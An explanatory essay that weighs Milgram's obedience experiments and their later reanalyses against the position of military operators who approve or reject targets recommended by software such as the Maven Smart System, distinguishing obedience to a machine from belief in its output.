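# Milgram's obedience experiments and operators who defer to automated targeting recommendations

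## Milgram's experiment and the argument drawn from it about weapons operators

In the early 1960s, the American social psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale University to measure how far ordinary adults would go in giving another person what they believed were painful electric shocks when a researcher told them to. Most of the men in his first published study continued to the highest shock level. The result became one of the best known in psychology, and writers have since applied it to situations far outside the laboratory.

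Armed forces now use software that recommends targets, and a human operator reviews each recommendation and approves or rejects it. This operator is the human whom militaries promise to keep "in the loop". Critics cite Milgram's experiments to argue that operators will tend to approve the software's recommendations and will feel less responsible for what follows. The strength of this argument depends on what Milgram found and on how closely an operator's position resembles that of his participants.

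### The 1963 experiment

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding communities, using a newspaper advertisement and letters that sought volunteers for a study of memory and learning. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each man received $4.50 for turning up and could keep it whatever happened afterwards.

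Each session involved a volunteer participant and two men playing roles. A 31-year-old biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter, who gave the instructions. A mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant, trained by Milgram, played the learner. The experimenter explained that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, and had the participant and the learner draw slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips read "Teacher", so the participant always got that part. The learner was strapped into a chair in an adjoining room, with an electrode on his wrist that was supposedly connected to a shock generator. The experimenter said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

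The participant read out a list of word pairs, then tested the learner on them. For each wrong answer he had to announce a voltage, give the shock, and go one switch higher the next time. The generator had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, under labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and ended in "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but each participant was given a real 45-volt shock from the machine before he began, which made the machine more convincing.

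The learner followed a fixed schedule of answers, about three in four of them wrong. He made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on. The learner pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the participant heard nothing more from him.

When a participant refused to go on, the experimenter used four prompts in order. He began with a polite request to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally told the man, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the man still refused after the fourth, the session ended, and the experimenter had no way to penalize him.

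All 40 men went as far as 300 volts. Five refused to go past that point, four stopped after one more shock, and another five stopped between 330 and 375 volts. The remaining 26, or 65 percent, continued to 450. Milgram had described the procedure beforehand to 14 Yale psychology students, who on average expected about 1 person in 100 to get that far. The men who obeyed were often in distress. Sweating, trembling and stuttering were common across the sample, and 14 of the 40 laughed nervously or smiled. In interviews afterwards, the men rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.4 out of 14 on average, which suggests that most of them believed the shocks were real.

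In 1963, Milgram listed thirteen features of the situation and thought that nine of them helped to explain so much obedience. Yale's name made the study respectable, and its purpose seemed worthwhile. The participant and the learner had both apparently volunteered, the draw for their roles looked fair, and the participant had promised his help. He had only a vague idea of what a psychologist may ask of a volunteer, and nobody to talk it over with. The learner also kept answering up to 300 volts, which a participant could take as willingness to go on. The other four features described the conflict, including how quickly it arose and how little time it left for reflection.

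Milgram offered these as ideas to test. He had some evidence on payment, since 43 unpaid Yale undergraduates behaved much like the paid men. But he reported only one main condition in the paper, so he could not show which of the other features mattered. He did not suggest anywhere in it that participants had stopped feeling responsible.

### The agentic state, and two ways to lose responsibility

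Eleven years later, in *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram (1974) argued that a person who enters a system of authority stops regarding his actions as his own. He called this the agentic state, in which someone "sees himself as an agent for carrying out another person's wishes". Its opposite is autonomy, in which a person sees himself as acting on his own behalf.

Milgram thought that a person entered the agentic state only under certain conditions. He must see somebody as a legitimate authority and consider himself subject to that authority. A spectator at a parade, for example, does not turn left when the colonel shouts the order. The orders must also fit the authority's role. Once in the agentic state, according to Milgram, the person attends closely to the authority, pays little attention to the victim, and accepts the authority's account of the situation. He feels responsible to the authority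 but no longer for the act itself. He still has a conscience, in Milgram's view, but he now applies it to how well he has done his job.

Milgram cited remarks from the interviews as evidence, such as "I was just doing what I was told." He insisted that these were honest reports of a state of mind, not just an alibi. But participants made them after the experiment, when they had something to excuse, so the remarks cannot show that a loss of responsibility came first and caused the obedience.

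Milgram himself applied the idea to military settings, writing in the preface to the 1974 book that the change in thinking is essentially similar in a psychological laboratory and in the control room of a nuclear missile site. He granted "enormous differences" between an experimenter's orders and a commander's orders in war, but he expected them to strengthen obedience, because a commander can enforce his orders and war brings an urgency that a laboratory cannot match.

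In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (2002) distinguished displaced from diffused responsibility, which Milgram's account tends to blur together. People displace responsibility when they see their acts as dictated by an authority, who then seems to carry the blame. They diffuse it when many people take part and each contribution looks small, as with divided labour or group decisions. The 1963 set-up, with one man giving orders and another at the switches, encouraged displacement. Diffusion better fits a later variation in which the participant only read out the words while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 people continued to the end.

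Bandura also wrote that Milgram told participants he took full responsibility for the consequences. The experimenter's script in the 1963 paper contains no such assurance, so according to the published procedure, most men obeyed without anyone offering to take the blame.

Both processes could occur around a targeting system. An operator might think that the commander wanted the strike (displacement), or that analysts, a lawyer and a computer all had a part in it (diffusion). If a military makes one commander answerable for every strike, it reduces diffusion but may make displacement easier for everyone below that commander.

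### What a targeting system gives an operator

A decision-support system is software that recommends a target or action, which a human may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human input. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats the two as distinct policy problems.

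A prominent current example is the Maven Smart System, which runs on software from Palantir. US forces used it in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have managed before.

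Approving a strike is one part of a longer process. Defense One (2026) relays a description of the steps by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with available munitions, a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail, and planners turn the database into a war plan. Maven gives these people a common interface that simplifies their tasks.

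An operator may therefore see a proposed target on a map, some of the intelligence behind it and a suggested weapon. Someone then has to decide whether the system has identified the object correctly, whether the object is a lawful target, whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable, and whether to strike now. Forces differ in how they divide these decisions among the operator, the commander and the lawyer.

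Approving a target can take little physical effort and little time. Janes (2026), the defence publisher, understood from Palantir representatives that a human can approve a target and leave the system to connect the sensor to the weapon. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare and Its Implications for Behavioral Ethics*, from the University of Texas, quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt useless "apart from being a stamp of approval". One officer's account cannot establish how common this was, but critics worry about cases like this.

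Some of that worry is about automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, including a failure to look for or heed evidence against it. Automation bias can occur without an order or a struggle with conscience, because the operator may simply believe the machine. Operators do not always show this bias. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel that instead found algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement.

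Critics want operators to exercise meaningful human control. The content of this standard is contested, but its core demand is that people have real, informed influence over the use of force, beyond a formal power to approve. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with bringing the idea to the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons. Roff and Moyes, in their briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, base the idea on two premises, one of which is that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

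### Cummings and the moral buffer

Mary Cummings, then an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied these concerns to the design of weapon interfaces in a series of papers from 2003 to 2006. In *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces* (2003), she used the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a missile that a controller can redirect in flight with the click of a mouse, as a case study. She warned that a user-friendly interface for such a weapon might act as a "moral buffer", weakening controllers' sense of responsibility and letting them decide quickly without thinking through the consequences. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) extended the discussion to highly autonomous weapons, including swarms, which leave people even further from the decision.

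Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, used Milgram to apply the argument to decision-support systems. She began with physical distance. Following the military psychologist Dave Grossman, she held that resistance to killing falls as range increases, and that soldiers who fire from far away almost never refuse. Some missiles in use by then could hit a target more than 1,000 miles away. Emotional distance adds to the effect, and the form that most concerned her was what Grossman calls mechanical distancing, in which a video screen or thermal sight separates the user from the person who dies.

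Cummings cited Milgram's work as evidence about distance, reporting that 70 percent of participants refused to give the shocks when they could see the learner, against 35 percent when he was remote. The lower figure matches the 14 of 40 men who refused in 1963, although they had some contact with the learner because they heard him pounding. The higher figure matches a condition in which participants also had to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate. Distance from the victim did make obedience easier, but a human experimenter gave the orders in both conditions, so the comparison cannot show that people obey machines.

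Cummings's argument also depends on a separate claim, that users may come to perceive the computer as a legitimate authority. She noted that people readily treat computers as if they were human, and that airline pilots ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight automation. She also cited interviews with 29 male computer science undergraduates, whose answers suggested that they held computers at least partly responsible for errors. This is evidence that people attribute agency and blame to machines, but much weaker evidence that anyone would act against conscience because a machine recommended it. Milgram's 1974 book provides some support for her argument, since he observed that participants treated "the experiment" as an impersonal force with demands of its own, although a man in a grey coat was in the room voicing those demands.

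Cummings described a moral buffer as an interface or automated recommendation that lets users distance themselves from the harm they do. She related it to Bandura's work on moral disengagement but distinguished the buffer as the artefact or process through which people may disengage. It can help users displace responsibility onto the computer when they treat it as the authority, or diffuse responsibility when they treat it as another member of the group making the decision. Even decoration could contribute, and Cummings objected that the cheerful dog used as the help feature in one military planning tool added a sense of detachment to planning people's deaths.

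Cummings drew a parallel with APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a quantitative tool that hospitals use to determine when an illness has reached the stage where treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation in decisions about life support. Cummings feared that, because its recommendations had been consistently accurate, overworked staff would rely on it until its output became the default, and could then tell themselves that the computer had made the decision. The case illustrates how an advisory tool might gain authority that nobody meant to give it, but it is conjecture, because she described what medical staff could do and presented no evidence that they had done it.

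Near the end of the article, Cummings added that the users of a weapon interface "will be decision makers with authority and not subordinates" who merely follow orders. This fits poorly with the appeal to Milgram, whose agentic state is by definition the condition of a subordinate. Cummings worried that people who hold authority will come to feel and act as though they did not, which may well happen but is not something Milgram tested.

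### The argument in four premises

Cummings was writing for designers, and mostly asked them to take care. The same materials also support a broader argument against relying on human approval as a safeguard:

1. Told to by an authority, ordinary people often harm others against their own judgement.
2. An operator stands to a targeting system as the participant stood to the experimenter.
3. The effect survives military training, command and real stakes.
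4. A human approval step therefore does not by itself secure human control.

Milgram's 1963 result bears directly only on the claim about ordinary people and authority. The comparison between operator and participant is an analogy, and Cummings's own remark about decision-makers counts against it. Milgram gave reasons to expect more obedience from soldiers in war than from participants in his laboratory, but those reasons cannot replace a test. The statement about human control is the argument's conclusion, and it could be true even if the rest of the argument failed. An operator who has 20 seconds and cannot check the intelligence behind a recommendation has little control over the strike, even if he or she is willing to defy an order.

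## What made people obey in Milgram's laboratory, and how an operator's position compares

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment, and the 65 percent obedience rate in his 1963 paper came from only one of them. The share of participants who continued to 450 volts ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the version. Anyone who applies the experiments to weapons operators therefore has to decide which versions an operator's position resembles.

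### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram usually compared his versions in pairs, with only 20 or 40 people in each, so chance may explain some of the differences he reported. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of the versions, leaving out two in which a participant could reach 450 volts only by disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 people in the pooled versions, 323 (43.6 percent) went to the end, and the other 56.4 percent refused at some point.

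The three researchers coded each version for 14 features and used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Eight features made a difference. People were less likely to reach 450 volts if the experimenter let them choose the shock level, if he was out of the room, if two experimenters disagreed, or if other participants rebelled. The same was true if the learner was close by, if the learner was a friend or relative, or if participants had to press the switch themselves. Surprisingly, people obeyed a peer somewhat more than a researcher when the other features were held constant. This may be a statistical artefact, because the versions with a peer in charge also differed in other ways.

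Yale's name, which Milgram had listed among his explanations in 1963, had no detectable effect. Obedience fell to 19 of 40 when he moved the experiment to a dingy office in Bridgeport, but this drop could not be distinguished from chance in the regression. The synthesis is also limited because Milgram did not vary the features systematically. Only one version had experimenters who disagreed, and only one used friends or relatives, so each of those estimates depends on 20 people.

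### Matching the conditions to an operator

The table pairs eight of the conditions with features of an operator's position. Nick Haslam and colleagues compiled the rates. The pairing is an interpretation, since Milgram did not design the conditions with weapons operators in mind.

| Condition | Went to 450 volts | Similar feature of an operator's position |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room, voice unheard | 26 of 40 | The people at the target are out of sight and hearing |
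| Another person pressed the switch | 37 of 40 | Someone else launches the weapon |
| Experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 | No commander is present |
| Experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | The prompt to act comes from a machine |
| A peer without authority suggested the level | 4 of 20 | The software recommends but holds no rank |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting instructions | 4 of 20 | The software and a lawyer disagree |
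| Two other participants refused to go on | 4 of 40 | Colleagues object to the strike |
| Participant chose the level | 1 of 40 | The operator may reject the target |

Two of Milgram's conditions support the analogy, but neither fits exactly. In one, participants left the switch to someone else. In the other, they could not hear the learner's voice, but the learner still pounded on the wall at 300 volts. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions* reports that every participant obeyed in a pilot study with no sound at all. An operator looking at a marker on a map may get as little feedback as the people in that pilot, while one watching live video may get more.

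In one version of the experiment, another person gave the shocks and the participant only read out the word pairs. Of the 40 participants, 37 obeyed, and they could have stopped the shocks only by walking out. An operator who gives final approval is in nearly the opposite position, because the strike does not go ahead until he or she decides. The participants' position was closer to that of an analyst who adds a building to the target database, or a planner who matches it with a munition. Milgram's article *The Perils of Obedience*, taken from his 1974 book, reported that these participants held the man at the switch responsible. Staff around a targeting system could likewise hold the operator responsible.

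Cummings relied on Milgram most directly for the effect of distance from the victim, but her figure of 70 percent refusing comes from the condition in which participants held the learner's hand on the shock plate. When the learner was only in the same room, 16 of 40 participants obeyed, so the correct refusal rate when participants could see him is 60 percent. Her general point holds, because obedience still fell as the learner came closer. But the 60 percent figure is the relevant one for interface design, because a better screen could at most let an operator see the victim.

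The conditions that count against the analogy are also imperfect matches for an operator's position. When participants could choose any shock level, the average was under 60 volts, which suggests that few of them wanted to hurt anyone. But a targeting system proposes a particular target for the operator to approve or reject. A closer match may be a condition in which three people each named a shock level and the lowest was used. Two were actors, who spoke first and always asked for a stronger shock. The real participant could keep the shock low without the others' agreement, much as an operator can veto a strike, and only 7 of 40 let it rise to 450 volts.

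No one had given the peer who suggested shock levels any authority. In another version, the experimenter put the peer in charge before leaving, and 11 of 20 participants obeyed. Software that a commander has adopted and told the staff to use is more like the appointed peer. Nick Haslam and colleagues attributed the lower rate of obedience to the first peer to the absence of a clear instruction to increase the shocks, not to the peer's lack of standing. If they are right, whether someone tells operators to approve the software's recommendations may matter more than whether operators see it as an authority.

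Sources differ on the two conditions in which other people challenged the experimenter. Milgram wrote that nobody gave a shock past the point where the two experimenters disagreed. The synthesis reports that 4 of 20 participants went to the end, because it used the second part of a two-part session. The first part had stopped at 150 volts. Econlib (2017) quotes a replication of the rebellious-peer condition in which participants watched one person refuse and obeyed just as much as before, so one dissenting colleague may not be enough to reduce obedience.

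In many of the conditions with low obedience rates, participants could also stop without confronting anyone. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites an analysis that divided Milgram's conditions on this basis. An average of 55 percent of participants went to the end when stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 11 percent when it did not. Rejecting a recommendation on a screen involves no such clash, unless a commander is standing behind the operator and wants the strike.

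### Doubts about what participants believed and heard

A participant who thinks the shocks are fake does not believe he is harming anyone, so his obedience is weak evidence about his conscience. Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, compared what participants believed with how far they went, but Milgram did not publish the results. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed them in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. They had questionnaires from 656 participants, according to Dolan (2019) in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*. People who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter.

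Interviews recorded immediately after the sessions support the same conclusion. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes a study by Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz of 91 of these interviews, including 46 with people who had obeyed to the end. Among those 46, 72 percent said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed, and just under 60 percent said that they had been following instructions.

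People who had just given 450 volts had an obvious motive to say they never thought it was dangerous, and participants in the 1963 study had rated the last shocks as extremely painful. But some of the remarks in the interviews do not express disbelief. One man, who apparently trusted the experimenter to prevent real harm, told him, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." An operator could similarly assume that the lawyer or the software would have flagged a bad target, and approve the target without any struggle between conscience and authority.

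Recordings also show that the experimenter often departed from the four scripted prompts. In an example Milgram published, a participant he called Fred Prozi asked who would take responsibility if anything happened to the learner. The experimenter said he would, and Prozi went on to 450 volts. So Bandura's remark that Milgram offered to take responsibility was true of at least one session. These departures make it harder to know how much pressure produced the obedience. They weaken the comparison with a military less, since no commander has to stop after four prompts.

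Participants also broke the experiment's rules. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reported on David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. Participants were supposed to follow five steps for each shock: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. Those who obeyed to the end broke this routine in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 percent for those who eventually refused. The most common violation among the obedient was reading the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. The experimenter rarely objected. We can't tell from the tapes why people did this, and stress may be enough to explain it. Still, participants kept giving shocks without properly following the steps that gave the shocks a purpose,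 and a hurried targeting team might likewise skip its checks and keep approving strikes.

*Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) takes the criticism further, arguing that Milgram refined his procedure to get high compliance and that the interviews pressed participants to explain themselves in terms of obedience. Yet Lönnqvist accepts that the experiments show that situations influence behaviour. Replications support that more modest claim. In a Polish study described in *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* (Smith, 2017), 90 percent of 80 participants pressed the tenth switch, the last one the researchers used. Such replications stop early for ethical reasons, so they cannot establish how many people would have continued through all 30 switches. In Milgram's 1963 study, all 40 men got past the tenth switch, but 14 of them later refused to continue.

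### Obedience or commitment to a cause

Engaged followership is a rival explanation of Milgram's results, which holds that participants kept giving shocks because they identified with the experimenter's cause, science. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, who developed the theory, argue that participants listened to both the experimenter and the learner, and that their behaviour depended on which they identified with more.

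The fourth prompt, which told participants that they had no choice, is the only one of the four that is plainly an order, and it almost always failed. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, restaged five of Milgram's conditions with 14 professional actors, who played characters they had developed and did not know what the experiment would involve. Ten reached the fourth prompt, and nine of those stopped at once. Actors tended to give higher shocks the more they identified with the experimenter relative to the learner, with a correlation of 0.56. However, the sample was small, and the actors rated their identification afterwards, when they knew how far they had gone.

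Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, had 40 male students give shocks to a computer-generated learner. The students read the correct answers more loudly than the wrong ones, apparently to help him, and those who identified strongly with science helped more and hesitated longer before giving shocks. The researchers said this refuted the agentic state. The results count against Milgram's claim that obedient people pay little attention to the victim, but the loudness of the students' voices cannot show whether they felt less responsible, as he also claimed.

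If people obey for the sake of a cause, they should obey more when the cause is more impressive. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, tested this online by asking people to choose insulting adjectives for groups in 30 photographs, a much milder act than hurting a person. The groups became steadily more likeable, from the Ku Klux Klan to a family in a park. In the first study, participants who thought they were helping neuroscience completed 22.8 pictures on average, compared with 18.1 for those who thought they were helping social science. A second study found the same effect but a third did not, possibly because social science had gained prestige during the Covid-19 pandemic.

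Grzyb and Dolinski reject the theory, pointing to research in which participants obeyed just as much when the experiment was presented as a commercial marketing test. Fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants in the Hollander and Turowetz interviews mentioned the importance of the experiment. Grzyb and Dolinski also answer the point about the fourth prompt by arguing that it broke an agreement, since the experimenter had promised participants they could leave and then told them they had no choice.

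The agentic state, the explanation Grzyb and Dolinski prefer, also has problems. When Milgram asked participants to divide up the responsibility for the learner's suffering, fully obedient people assigned only slightly more of it to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that people may have felt differently while they were giving the shocks. That is possible, but the central claim of Milgram's theory still lacks direct evidence.

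### Teaching the learner or only checking his answers

Grzyb and Dolinski tried to change how responsible participants felt. They argued that Milgram's "teachers" were really examiners, because they never taught the learner anything and so had no reason to blame themselves for his mistakes. In their experiment, 40 people played the usual examiner's role, and the learner, an actor, memorized pairs of syllables alone for eight minutes before the test. Another 40 people spent those eight minutes teaching him the pairs until he made no errors. The shocks then followed Milgram's procedure up to the tenth switch, marked 150 volts, except that the learner did not demand to be let out.

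Four of the examiners refused to finish, compared with nine of the teachers. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and a Bayesian analysis leaned towards no difference. The experimenter had to prompt the teachers significantly more often (p = 0.025). The study therefore provides modest evidence that teaching made people more reluctant, but little evidence that it made them disobey. It also cannot show that responsibility was the cause, because the researchers did not measure responsibility and the teachers had spent more time with the learner.

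An operator who only reviews the software's output resembles the examiner. One who helped to assemble the intelligence on a target might feel more responsible for mistakes in it and hesitate more. But the teachers had also worked with the person they were about to shock, and may have come to like him. An operator who prepares a target file forms no such bond with the people at the target, and might even be keener for the strike to go ahead after investing time in it.

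### An operator who believes in the mission

Most of Milgram's participants had no stake in memory research before they arrived, whereas many operators presumably believe in the war they are fighting. On Milgram's theory this should make little difference, because a believer and a sceptic would both approve the target if a legitimate commander wanted it struck, and both would feel that the commander was to blame for the result.

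Engaged followership predicts that the believer would approve more readily than the sceptic and would not feel pushed into it. The believer might accept full responsibility and be proud of the work. Reminding such operators that they are accountable would then do little to restrain them, because they would not have displaced any responsibility. Their understanding of the mission would matter more. The students who identified with science took more trouble to help the learner, so an operator who regards protecting civilians as part of the mission might examine each target more carefully. That care has limits, since only 6 of the 40 students asked to quit.

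If people obey mainly because they trust someone else to prevent real harm, belief in the mission matters only where it increases that trust. In that case, evidence that a target is a family home should change an operator's mind. If people obey mainly to avoid a confrontation, such evidence may not be enough. An operator who believes in the mission but has come to doubt a target could easily reject it when alone with the software, but might still approve it in front of a commander who had asked for the strike.

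## Whether operators obey a machine or believe it

An operator may approve a recommendation because it seems to carry authority or because it seems likely to be true. Milgram's experiments are the wrong comparison for an operator who simply believes the software, because that operator has no sense of acting against conscience.

### Two operators and one wrong target

Suppose targeting software marks a warehouse as a weapons store, but an aid agency keeps food there. Two operators, Ellis and Grant, review the recommendation separately. Ellis sees unguarded lorries coming and going in daylight and thinks the software is probably wrong. But her commander wants the team to get through the list and has told them to rely on the system, so she feels bound to approve the target. Grant sees the same lorries but assumes the software has used intercepted messages or older images that he hasn't seen,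 so he believes the recommendation and approves the target too.

The log shows identical clicks from Ellis and Grant, but only Ellis acted against her own judgement, as Milgram thought his obedient participants had. Grant acted on his own judgement after the software had changed it, which may be automation bias but is not obedience. Either of them might later blame the machine, so a moral buffer could form in both cases.

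Ellis needs to be able to reject a recommendation without being penalized. Her commander could make clear that rejections are welcome, or let operators register doubts privately. Telling her how often the software is wrong would do little, because she already thinks it is wrong. Grant needs that information, and he also needs to see the evidence behind the recommendation and have enough time to check it. A right to refuse would not help him, because he does not want to refuse. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* proposes remedies that would mostly help Grant, including standards for how well users must understand a system and attention to the design of its interface.

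Real operators may both obey a machine and believe it. A commander who adopts a system and tells staff to use it gives an order, but also implies that someone has tested the system and found it good. Cummings claims that users may see the computer as a legitimate authority. This could mean that they feel they must comply with it, or that they regard it as an expert. Only the first is close to what Milgram described.

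An experiment could distinguish obedience from belief by privately asking operators what they think the target is, before and after they see the recommendation, and then asking for their decision. Ellis would keep answering "food store" while approving the strike, whereas Grant's answer would change. Researchers could also independently vary the software's stated accuracy and whether a commander has told operators to follow it. More approvals at higher stated accuracy would suggest belief, while more approvals under an order would suggest obedience.

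### Obeying a robot

People sometimes obey machines. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a humanoid robot acted as the experimenter for 20 people and a professor did so for another 20. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 90 percent of each group pressed all ten shock switches, up to 150 volts. The two people who disobeyed the professor refused at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who disobeyed the robot refused at the eighth.

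The result suggests that a machine can stand in for Milgram's experimenter, but the procedure was unlikely to reveal a difference between the two, because nearly everyone gets that far under a human experimenter, as did the examiners whom Grzyb and Dolinski tested later. The groups were also small. If 18 out of 20 people obey, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. And the participants knew they were in a psychology study, so they may have felt they were obeying the researchers who had set up the robot.

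Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) used a duller task in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* and found that 63 percent of people obeyed a robot supervisor, compared with 75 percent for a human one. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, participants had to change the extensions of computer files, and the supervisor urged them on if they paused for more than ten seconds. Participants supervised by the robot changed 224 files on average, compared with 355 for those supervised by the human.

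Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a task closer to military work. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles, coached by a human or a robot, and could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them to keep practising, in wording adapted from Milgram's prompts. In a sample of 91 US Air Force Academy cadets, those with a human coach kept practising for nearly 28 minutes after first asking to move on, compared with between 8 and 11 minutes for those with a robot, depending on the robot. Participants complied no more with a robot about six feet tall than with a modified robot vacuum cleaner.

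The human coach in that study was a fourth-year cadet and most of the pool were first-years, so seniority may explain part of the difference. But 60 civilian students showed much the same pattern, at about 22 minutes for a human and 10 for a robot. The cadets, who live under a strict chain of command, were no more compliant with robots than the civilians. Several participants complained that the coach's feedback hadn't helped them, and Haring and colleagues suggest that this may have weakened the robots' authority. If so, even when a machine gives orders, people's obedience depends partly on whether they think it is any good.

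In all three studies, the machine told people to keep doing something. Targeting software usually gives no such order, and few people continued to the highest shock in Milgram's conditions without one. The robot studies show that Ellis's kind of approval is possible, but they give little reason to think it would be common if the only pressure came from the software.

### Believing a robot that disagreed at random

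Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested something closer to Grant's position. Their participants played drone operators who had to kill enemies and spare civilians. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol that meant either "enemy" or "civilian ally". One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried.

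Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told them the decisions were theirs. It disagreed in half the rounds, regardless of who was right. Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of drone strike damage so that they would take the task seriously.

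In Experiment 1, 135 university students reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed with them and about 1 percent of the cases where it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. Accuracy fell because the robot disagreed at random with participants who were usually right the first time, so it was usually wrong when it contradicted them.

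Experiment 2, conducted online with 423 American adults, found a larger effect. Participants reversed 67.3 percent of their identifications after a disagreement, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. Some worked with an animated humanoid and others with a plain machine whose verdicts appeared only in a text box once the task had begun. Participants reversed their identifications in 65.1 percent of disagreements with the plain machine and 67.9 percent of those with the humanoid. This result matters for targeting systems because they have no face and rarely present arguments.

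Holbrook and colleagues argue that people changed their minds mainly because they thought the robot was competent. In both experiments, participants who rated it as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. In Experiment 2, participants gave the robot an average of 3.8 out of 5 for ability at the task and themselves 2.9. They were more likely to follow the robot the further they rated it above themselves. If people had deferred to the robot's authority regardless of its ability, these ratings should have mattered less.

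The researchers allow that participants may have conformed for other reasons as well as trust. They collected the ratings after the task, when people who had followed the robot had a reason to call it intelligent. In Experiment 1, participants who reversed their answer were no more confident in the new one than in the old one (about 48 on the scale for both), so some of them may have just gone along with the robot. But they had been much less sure to begin with than those who kept their answer (49 against 66), and a person who only faintly remembers a symbol might sensibly let a second opinion decide.

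If many participants had privately kept their own view and obeyed the robot only when deciding whether to fire the missile, their decisions would have followed the robot much more often than their identifications did. But the rates were close, at 61.9 percent for decisions and 58.3 percent for identifications in Experiment 1, and 66.7 and 67.3 percent in Experiment 2. So there is little sign of people like Ellis. This is not conclusive, because participants gave their second identification to the same robot that had just contradicted them, and some may have changed it to avoid an argument.

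Participants were less willing to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so they were harder to talk into a strike than out of one. This complicates a comparison with Milgram. Holbrook and colleagues also say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and that researchers should repeat the work with people who have relevant expertise.

### Earlier experiments with faulty cockpit aids

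Psychologists studied this kind of reliance in aviation in the 1990s. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while also watching a map and a set of gauges. The aid gave instructions on when to press a button in response to the map or gauges. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always accurate. On six occasions those instruments contradicted the aid's instruction, and the students followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of them. Only one person never did. Skitka calls following an incorrect instruction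 an error of commission. The students also made errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of six events that the aid did not signal, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. The aided group still did better across all 100 events, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7, because the aid was usually right.

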